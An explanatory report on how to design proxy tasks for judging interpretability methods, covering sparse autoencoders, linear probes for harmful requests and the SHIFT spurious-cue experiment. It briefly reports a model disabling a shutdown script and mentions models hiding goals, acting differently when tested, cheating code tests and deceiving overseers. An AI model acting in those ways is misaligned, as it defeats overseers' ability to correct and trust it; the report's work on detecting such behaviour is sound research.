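# What makes a good proxy task for evaluating interpretability methods

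## What a proxy task is, and five criteria for judging one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, contains billions of numbers called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers can inspect every weight, but the weights have no labels, so inspection alone does not reveal why the model gave one answer and not another. Many AI safety researchers hope that interpretability will eventually help with questions on which a model's own statements are poor evidence, such as whether it pursues a goal its developers did not intend or behaves well only when it detects a test.

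Nobody can yet check directly whether a method would answer such questions about a future system, so researchers test their methods on today's models. A *proxy task* is an objective task on today's models whose result researchers take as evidence of progress towards a safety use they cannot yet test, called the task's *target use*. For example, one team can train a model to have a secret goal and ask a second team, which does not know the goal, to find it. The target use is finding hidden goals that arise in future systems without anyone planting them. The design of the task affects how strong the second team's success is as evidence that its method would work on those systems.

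### What interpretability methods do

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Each layer receives lists of numbers, transforms them with its weights and passes on the results. These intermediate numbers, which change with the input, are the model's *activations*. Most interpretability methods read or alter them.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and checks whether the total passes a threshold. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the model's activations on each, and fits the coefficients so that the totals separate the two groups. This requires labelled examples, so the researcher has to know in advance what to look for.

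A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change what the model does. Finding one can be very simple. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how researchers at Anthropic took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted that difference from the model's activations to make it act less as if someone were testing it.

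A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, which it learns for itself. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues set out in *SAEBench* (2025), a list of activations x passes through two steps:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h gives the strength of one dictionary feature, or *latent*, and x̂ is the reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises

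‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a given latent and guess which concept it stands for.

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods for finding or changing it. They usually make one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen data. The secret-goal game uses a model organism.

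*White-box* methods use a model's weights or activations, while *black-box* methods use only its inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this distinction as separate from whether a method explains the model or merely makes use of it. For example, subtracting a steering vector uses the internals without explaining much, while reading a model's written reasoning can explain a good deal without using the internals. Mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense means using the internals to understand behaviour.

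### Why internal scores did not settle usefulness

Researchers who propose a better SAE have usually defended it with two measurements of the SAE itself, the number of latents active on an input (L0) and the fidelity of the reconstruction. A common measure of fidelity is *loss recovered*. Researchers record the model's prediction error with its normal activations, with the activations at one layer set to zero, and with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. If the three errors are 2.0, 10.0 and 2.4, loss recovered is (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0), or 0.95, which means that using the reconstruction instead of zeros eliminates 95% of the added error.

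It is unclear what to conclude from the 0.95. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving such figures and later concluded that it had learned little from them. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but when the error shrank without reaching zero, the team could not tell what anyone could use the SAE for.

The team also could not check the latents against a correct list, because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team point out, nobody has a list of the "true" features of a language model, and it is unclear whether one exists. Without such a list, a useless dictionary can still score well. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, exactly one of which activates on each input. It could assign a separate latent to every possible activation pattern and reconstruct all of them perfectly,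 but a reader would learn nothing about the model. A milder version occurs in practice. Because the training objective rewards using few latents, a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S" may activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%, on which a more specific latent activates instead.

Comparisons across many SAEs confirm that an SAE's scores don't reliably predict how useful it is. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional measures but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. Interpretability scores are not much better than reconstruction scores at predicting usefulness. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked SAEs by how interpretable their latents were and by how well those latents steered a model. The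 two rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Ties aside, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With many latents active at once, the relation sometimes reversed.

An imperfect reconstruction also weakens any reassurance an SAE might offer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats SAEs as simplified stand-ins for the model that can contain features the model lacks. If researchers search an SAE for a mechanism of deception and find none, they would need a further argument to show that the model has none either.

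### The turn to tasks

Calls to test interpretability on practical work predate SAEs. In February 2023, Stephen Casper's *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* opened a twelve-part series on the gap between interpretability research and engineering. He complained that researchers stopped once their results looked plausible. He examined a small sample, the four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in the title, and judged that none tied its method to anything of practical value.

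Casper gives the example of a unit in an image classifier that seems to stand for dogs. This interpretation is a hypothesis, and the unit's stronger response to pictures of dogs is only weak support for it, since the unit could be doing something more complicated that happens to correlate with dogs. If researchers delete the unit and the network can no longer recognise dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while everything else still works, then the interpretation has proved useful in practice. Casper proposed judging methods by whether they help people predict a system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, control the system through edits, or replace it with something simpler. In May 2023 he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that exploratory work can be valuable, but that applications matter partly because it is hard to tell whether the field is making progress until someone applies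 the knowledge.

In 2025, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, worried that interpretability findings might be illusory, or true but unimportant. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, illustrate the first problem. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that the maps looked just as convincing when the network had random weights and had learned nothing. Marks proposed testing methods on *downstream applications*, which are tasks whose goals don't refer to interpretability. Making a model more honest is one such task, but finding the circuit that implements a behaviour is not, because only an interpretability method could count as achieving it. If a method beats the alternatives at a downstream application in what Marks called a fair fight, its insights are less likely to be empty, even if the task is a toy.

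Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same reasoning to SAEs. They argued that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should make something possible now. They looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might plausibly have an edge. They chose detecting harmful requests, and SAEs did worse than linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods matched SAEs, and they called for tests on downstream tasks against strong baselines. A *baseline* is a simpler or non-interpretability method that attempts the same task. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

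In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team made this a general policy and gave up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. It credited Marks for the idea of downstream tasks but preferred the term "proxy task". It tied each task to a target use, which it calls a North Star, because a downstream task can show that an insight is true without showing that it matters. The team would replace a proxy task if success on it wouldn't convince them that they had made progress towards the target use. The word "proxy" is a reminder that people who optimise hard for a measure tend to end up with results that reflect its quirks. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

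The test is useful but leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy supports a strong conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the target. In the lie-detector example, "it detects deception" and "it detects admissions" predict the same benchmark score, so the score is not evidence for one over the other. A researcher who felt encouraged by the score would be mistaken, and the test as worded would not catch the mistake. The objection is sound, and it suggests a stricter test in which the researcher lists the possible shortcuts before running the experiment and checks that none of them would succeed on the task.

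Researchers also disagree about when to use proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic produced the steering result mentioned above, finds objective tasks valuable as a final check but less helpful during research. Part of his concern is that some measurements stop being informative once researchers optimise for them. If researchers adjust an intervention until a model's rate of misbehaviour changes, the change is no longer independent evidence of what the intervention does.

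Task scores can also be unreliable measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the measures in SAEBench, a widely used suite for comparing SAEs. Two of them are based on a practical task, removing a planted bias from a classifier, and both did badly. At one common setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation gave a single SAE an average score of 0.094 over five runs that differed only in their random seed, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them reliably. When researchers switched off 500 latents at a time, the scores on both measures fell as training went on, although the SAE should have been improving. Chanin recommends checking that a score rises with true quality wherever true quality is known, and that it stays the same when the same SAE is scored again.

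### Marks's argument from structural obstructions

Requiring that a task not mention interpretability still leaves thousands of candidates. Marks's principle for choosing among them starts from what developers want, which is for a network to behave in a certain way, such as never blackmailing its users. They don't care for its own sake how the network does this. To produce the behaviour, ordinary machine learning needs inputs like those the model will face and a way to grade its behaviour on them, such as labelled examples or a program that marks answers. An optimiser then adjusts the weights until the model earns good grades.

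If a fault shows up readily in a model's outputs, developers can collect instances, grade them and train the fault away, and this works extremely well. Marks infers that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary method on any behaviour that is easy to provoke and recognise, such as flattering the user or yielding to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). He considers most attempts to build more accurate classifiers from model internals similarly unpromising.

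Interpretability has better prospects where one of the two ingredients, such as the grading, is missing for a structural reason. For example, a model that writes software may exploit a flaw in the tests for its code so subtly that human reviewers miss it. The model's activations may still encode that the code is a cheat, so reading them could reveal this even if the model denies it when asked. Marks classes lie detection and the extraction of secrets as cases where the grading is missing.

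In other cases, the data that would expose a problem are missing. Suppose every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier trained on these images can score perfectly by recognising the hospital. The hospital is then a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to learn. Testing on these images can't reveal that the classifier relies on it. A harder case is a model that behaves well until it identifies, with certainty, a real opportunity to do harm. Developers can stage such opportunities, but if the model can always distinguish them from real ones, it will behave the same as a trustworthy model on every available example. Developers would then have to examine its computation to judge whether it does the right thing for the right reasons.

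Marks cautions that when data or grading fall short, the usual response of getting better data or better grading is often simpler than interpretability, and that outside a research setting people should probably try it first. A hospital group could move some patients or buy images from a third hospital, and for a medical product the expense might well be worth it. A problem that money can fix makes a weaker case for interpretability than one that no feasible data collection would fix. Even when ordinary training fails on a problem, interpretability can fail on it too.

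The argument is persuasive about where a comparison would be informative, and SAEs' losses to linear probes fit it, but it is still a heuristic. Google DeepMind recommends choosing problems where access to model internals should help, then trying prompting and other simple methods anyway, because the supposed obstacle to those methods may not exist.

### Five criteria

These arguments yield five criteria for a proxy task, each of which a researcher can check before investing much in the task.

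| Criterion | Question | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Does someone know the correct answer independently of the method under test? | Write the answer down before the method runs, and have someone else do the scoring. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Would ordinary training fail with the data a practitioner could realistically obtain? | Name the missing data or grading, estimate the cost of supplying it, and run the ordinary methods anyway. |
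| Safety relevance | Would success be good reason to believe in progress towards a named target use? | Look for a method that would pass the task and fail in the target use. |
| Realism | Do the model, the behaviour and the inputs resemble those of the target use? | List the differences, then repeat the experiment without the most suspicious one. |
| Sensitivity to understanding | Does a good score require a correct account of what drives the model's behaviour? | Enter a method that contains no such account, such as a keyword search, and compare the scores. |

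*Ground truth* can come from testing a prediction about the model's behaviour, as well as from a planted label. A team at Google DeepMind studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told it would be shut down partway through a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, a prompt giving shutdown absolute priority should end the behaviour, and with that prompt the model complied every time.

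*Resistance to plain supervised learning* turns Marks's argument into a requirement. *Safety relevance* combines Google DeepMind's test with the stricter check needed to answer the causal objection. It differs from *realism*, because a task can use a current commercial model and natural conversations but have nothing to do with safety. A task can also study hidden goals, a central safety problem, in a model so small or so artificially trained that the result may not carry over. Google DeepMind therefore expects stronger justification for projects on tiny models and constructed model organisms.

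*Sensitivity to understanding* is the most contested of the five. Marks reserves "interpretability" for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, which excludes a probe used only as a classifier. Google DeepMind's team accepts any method that works. Both positions are reasonable because they serve different needs. A developer who wants an alarm for harmful requests can ignore this criterion, but a researcher who claims to have explained why a model behaves as it does has to meet it. The shutdown experiment shows that black-box methods can meet it too.

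Several of the criteria conflict with each other. Ground truth is easiest to get in artificial settings. Chanin's audit used a synthetic system with 16,384 known features, so the complete correct dictionary was available, but the system contained no language, and two of the six measures could not run on it. A behaviour that arises naturally in a commercial model is realistic, but nobody can be sure what caused it.

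Ground truth also conflicts with resistance to supervised learning. Scoring a method requires correct answers, and anyone who has enough of them could train a classifier. Designers get around this by withholding the answers from the researchers attempting the task, so only the task's rules prevent supervised learning. Such a rule is legitimate if it imitates a shortage that the target use will face. For example, Google DeepMind suggests forbidding researchers to read a model's outputs, to simulate work on a system whose outputs humans can't understand. A rule that imitates no real shortage makes the task less realistic and makes the method under test look better than it is.

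A proxy task can also be relevant to safety without being sensitive to understanding, and vice versa. The steering result at Anthropic addressed a pressing problem with very little insight into the model, while the most demanding tests of understanding tend to use small systems that pose no danger.

Each of the seven cases below ends with a verdict on each criterion: met, partly met or not met. "Partly met" means that the check succeeds only under the condition given in the verdict. The report does not combine the verdicts into a total score, because a task that fails on realism may still be an excellent way to show that a method does not work.

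## Detecting harmful requests with probes

A company that runs a chatbot needs to notice when a user asks for help with something harmful, including when the user hides the request inside a jailbreak. Probes suit this job because they take little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only one weighted sum per prompt. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on this task in 2025.

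### The Google DeepMind experiment

An ordinary probe is *dense*, meaning that it gives a coefficient to each of the thousands of activations at a layer. It can therefore exploit many faint patterns in its training data, including spurious ones that don't hold elsewhere. A *sparse* probe uses only a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would represent each concept with one latent or a small group of them. A probe limited to those latents would have little room to exploit spurious patterns. The team expected dense probes to do better on data resembling the training set, because dense probes learn from labels and SAEs do not, but thought sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar data.

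The team trained on harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. It wrapped harmful requests in four jailbreaks and turned some into harmless prompts that still looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The labels followed the user's intent, so a request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied. The test on unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, data used other sources, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless rewordings, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

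The team scored the probes by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. Probes on a single latent did much worse and failed to fit even the training set. With between 5 and 20 latents, sparse probes classified in-distribution data almost perfectly, but unlike the dense probe, they lost accuracy out of distribution. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

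One possible cause of the gap was that the SAEs' training data contained no real chatbot conversations. Training the SAEs further on such conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so it could use everything the SAE had kept. Its AUC was lower than the ordinary dense probe's by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 out of distribution. With the retrained SAE, it was still 0.039 lower out of distribution. The SAEs were discarding information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but helped the probe on new ones.

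The dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could match it or do worse, but they could not beat it by a noticeable margin. Smith and colleagues would have found a near-tie encouraging, as long as the SAE probe worked in a meaningfully different way. A harder test set would have left more room for the SAE probes to outperform the dense probe.

SAEs did help check the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to represent question marks, which led the team to realise that Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

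### The same comparison on 113 datasets

If SAE probes fail on one task, that task may just be a poor fit for SAEs. In concurrent work, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 binary classification datasets, most of them unrelated to safety. One task is to predict whether a headline ran on the front page, and another is to decide whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

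With this many methods and datasets, SAE probes will come out on top somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore imitated a practitioner who tries every method in a toolkit on validation data and deploys the winner. They call this the "quiver of arrows". If B is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, the benefit of owning SAEs is

gain = AUC_test(best of B and S together) − AUC_test(best of B)

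where "best" means the method with the highest AUC on validation data. The gain is negative when an SAE probe looks best in validation and then does worse on the test.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average gain was slightly negative. The researchers had expected little gain in this setting, because dense probes work well when data are plentiful. They then created four harder conditions that might favour SAEs.

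| Condition | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No advantage for the SAE probe |
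| Distribution shift | Altered test prompts for 8 datasets, some of them translated | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The toolkit test works only if the validation data resemble the test data, which is why the last two conditions use a direct comparison.

In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent for mentions of living rooms that scored 0.99 on English text, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent did not respond at all to the French phrase, so its description as a latent for living rooms was misleading outside the data people had examined it on.

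Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset about misuse of biology. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). When Kantamneni and colleagues instead used the highest value on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline probe that could also use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to attend to. Another group reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety datasets, but compared them only with single-token probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in many choices, including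 how they select latents and train the classifier.

Simple baselines also matched SAEs at finding faults in datasets. In one dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have learned this from an ordinary logistic-regression probe, which also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both a latent for bad grammar and an ordinary probe exposed sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical.

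SAEs still have some advantage for finding spurious cues. Kantamneni and Engels found them considerably easier to use for this than ordinary probes, because public tools already describe SAE latents. They also expect an ordinary probe to miss a cue that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data, since the probe yields a single direction and an SAE yields many.

### What the failure shows about SAEs

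Marks disputed Google DeepMind's conclusion. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly and completely into latents that people could understand, sparse probes might still not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He found the arguments for this hypothesis somewhat weak, and noted that it isn't about SAEs or even neural networks. He valued the negative results, but as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, and he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help on this task.

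Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that a complete and crisp decomposition should have worked better. If people justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come a close second. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He added that this experiment was only one reason he had lost confidence in SAEs. Other applications had also failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived.

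A commenter on the post gave an example that supports Marks. Suppose the model has no concept of harmful intent as the benchmark defines it, but has a similar concept, "schmarmful" intent, which has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's. An SAE that found this concept would perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the SAE had described the model correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a basis made of the model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

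Marks is right that the sparse probes could have failed for reasons other than an imperfect SAE. His objection does not cover the probe on the reconstruction, though. That probe could use every latent, and an SAE with nothing missing would have reproduced the activations exactly, leaving the probe's performance unchanged. The loss of 0.048 is therefore due to defects in the SAEs. Nanda is also right that a developer choosing a detector for harmful requests had no reason to choose an SAE. Nanda's inference from the size of the gap is weaker, because a mismatch between the model's concepts and the benchmark's labels could also produce a gap.

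Synthetic data can show whether SAEs probe badly even when the right concepts exist. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from known features, each with its own direction, as SAEs assume. No SAE design they tried recovered the features perfectly, and the SAEs still performed poorly as probes. This supports Nanda's suspicion that the SAEs themselves are at fault, but it doesn't test Marks's claim about a perfect SAE.

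Marks would accept as fair an experiment in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of their shifted datasets. They had OpenAI's language model o1 rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC rose by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost through the shift. Three datasets are too few to settle the matter, and none involved a safety task.

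### Results from 2026

Newer SAEs have not changed the result of this comparison. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench's probing tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Chanin found a test of this kind to be the most reliable SAE measure in his audit, though it too was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), partly random SAEs came within 3–8% of trained ones on SAEBench's probing test when probes used five latents.

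The case for dense probes now looks weaker. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.9 for harmful intent, including on held-out evaluations, but a probe can score highly by detecting the prompts' vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared dense probes with a classifier that used only the text. He trained both on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts with alarming words in both the harmful and harmless classes, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. On types of prompt held out from training, probes on four models scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier scored 0.73, so the probes were detecting more than words. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged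 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

These figures are compatible with the score of 0.999 at Google DeepMind, whose team trained on about nine times as many prompts, including deliberately misleading ones. They show that such a score depends heavily on the training and test data. The Google DeepMind comparison didn't include a text-only classifier, so it's unknown how much of the dense probe's success came from wording. Replacing activations with SAE latents doesn't solve this problem, since *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts built on SAE features also exploit shortcuts in their datasets.

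A shortage of labels would not necessarily make the task more favourable to SAEs. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Spam is an easy concept, and the benefit of adding negatives did not clearly carry over to text messages. Still, a developer with only a few examples of misuse can train an ordinary probe and should try that before an SAE.

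### Verdict on the five criteria

Developers can easily collect labels like the ones used for scoring, so a ban on supervised learning would not reflect a real shortage of labels. The task is therefore useful for choosing a detector of harmful requests, but it is a poor test of whether a method explains a model.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Met | The researchers know each prompt's label before any probe runs, although borderline labels depend on a benchmark's definition of harm. |
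| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Not met | Labelled prompts are plentiful, and a dense probe trained on them scored 0.999 on unfamiliar data. |
| Safety relevance | Met | The target use is monitoring chatbots for misuse, and the test includes harmless prompts that would fool a simple keyword detector. |
| Realism | Partly met | The chat model and several of the jailbreaks are ones people really use, but most prompts come from benchmarks, so the verdict holds only if real requests resemble them. |
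| Sensitivity to understanding | Not met | The best method contains no account of how the model represents harm or what it does with that information. |

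## Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

Plentiful labels are enough to train a classifier that detects harmful requests. But when a spurious cue correlates with the labels throughout the training data, even thousands of correct labels may not be enough to train the right classifier, because the cue predicts the labels as well as the intended signal does.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set included only male professors and female nurses. They wanted a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses and works equally well on female professors and male nurses, although the training set contained neither.

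### Why ordinary training cannot separate profession from gender

Write y for profession (0 for professor, 1 for nurse) and g for gender (0 for man, 1 for woman). In the training set, y = g for every biography x. In the test set, all four combinations are equally common, so g carries no information about y. For any classifier f and any loss function L, every training example then satisfies

L(f(x), y) = L(f(x), g)

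Training f to predict profession is therefore the same optimisation problem as training it to predict gender. Validating on held-out biographies doesn't help, since a pure gender classifier would score perfectly on them too. Training on more biographies of male professors and female nurses doesn't help either. Which signal f learns depends on which is easier to extract, and gender is easy to extract because biographies use "he" and "she" so often.

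The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained in the ordinary way mostly learned gender. It got the profession right for 61.9% of the test biographies, but its output matched the person's gender for 87.4% of them. A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50% of the time. Because the four groups are equal in size, the two figures imply an average accuracy of about 99% on male professors and female nurses and about 25% on female professors and male nurses.

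Machine learning has many remedies for spurious cues. Developers can give more weight to rare groups, optimize performance on the group where the classifier does worst, or use labelled examples to erase a concept from the activations. Nearly all of these methods need some examples in which either the cue or the intended signal appears without the other, and this task forbids such data. Researchers may use the biased training set, the language model and ordinary unlabelled text.

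The rule simulates a shortage that can occur in practice. In the example of chest X-rays from two hospitals, reweighting the images cannot separate the disease from the hospital. The example draws on a 2018 report by Zech and colleagues that a pneumonia detector's performance varied between hospitals.

Marks and colleagues also describe a version of this problem that matters for safety. Suppose developers train a model with human feedback on tasks that people can check, then use it on harder tasks that they can't. During training, desirable behaviour and behaviour that merely wins the overseer's approval get the same rewards, so the data can't show whether the model learned to do the right thing or to please its overseer. The proxy task is meant to help prevent the second outcome.

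### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues applied their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), to a linear classifier that reads activations averaged over all the tokens of a biography. The activations come from Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. Marks and colleagues had already trained SAEs at many points in every layer of Pythia-70M.

The first step is to find the SAE features that the classifier depends on. If a feature has activation a on some biography, its effect is the change in the classifier's loss m when a is set to zero:

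effect = m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

Each SAE has tens of thousands of features, so running the model once for each would take too long. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

effect ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

This treats the loss as a straight line between a and zero. Since the loss curves, the researchers combined gradients from ten points in that range, which made the estimates more accurate in the early layers. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

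In the second step, a person decides what each of the 67 features stands for and whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers looked at the passages of general web text that activated each feature most, and at the words whose probability changed most when the feature was removed. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to write "husband" or "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to profession. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

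The third step sets those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs. This can also damage the intended signal, so an optional fourth step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still set to zero. The labels are still as ambiguous as before, but the classifier can no longer learn from most of the gender information.

### SHIFT's results

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with a *concept bottleneck*, which restricts the classifier's inputs. They picked 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar the model's activations on each biography were to its representation of each word, then trained a classifier on those 20 numbers alone.

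Several other comparisons break the rules by using labels from the balanced data. The *oracle* is a classifier trained on the balanced data with the correct profession labels. Another comparison removes the 55 features that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced data, and a third does the same with neurons. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession.

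| Method | Profession accuracy | Match with gender (ideal: 50%) | Worst-group accuracy | Uses balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | No |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | No |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | No |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | No |
| Neurons removed using labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | Yes |
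| Features removed using labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | Yes |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | Yes |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three percentage points of the oracle's accuracy on the worst group and matched its overall accuracy on profession, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. The researchers tuned the training settings for the ordinary classifier and the oracle but not for SHIFT, so favourable tuning doesn't explain the result.

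Removing the features that people judged irrelevant gave the same profession accuracy as removing those identified using the labels, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher with the human judgements. Reading the features therefore gave the researchers information at least as useful as the labels, which they had chosen not to use when judging the features.

SHIFT also depended on units that people could interpret. The researchers tried the procedure on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the neurons most involved in this task an average interpretability score of 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the SAE features. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

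Marks and colleagues did not test whether SHIFT can remove a cue that nobody has identified in advance, although they present it as a way to do so. They planted the gender cue and judged the features themselves. A person who did not know the cue might have misread some of the 67 features or kept some that only correlate with gender. With little extra work, a second team could have judged the features without being told how the training set was made.

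### Deleting the gendered words

In 2025, Marks reported that he had learned of a much simpler method that is competitive with SHIFT on this task. It deletes every gendered word from the biographies and then trains a classifier as usual. He and his colleagues had missed this better baseline because the concept bottleneck was the only reasonable one they could think of within the rules.

The researchers had noted that many of the features their classifier relied on simply detected gendered pronouns or names. In hindsight, this was a hint, because if a cue consists mostly of a few dozen words, removing the features that detect those words should have a similar effect to removing the words themselves.

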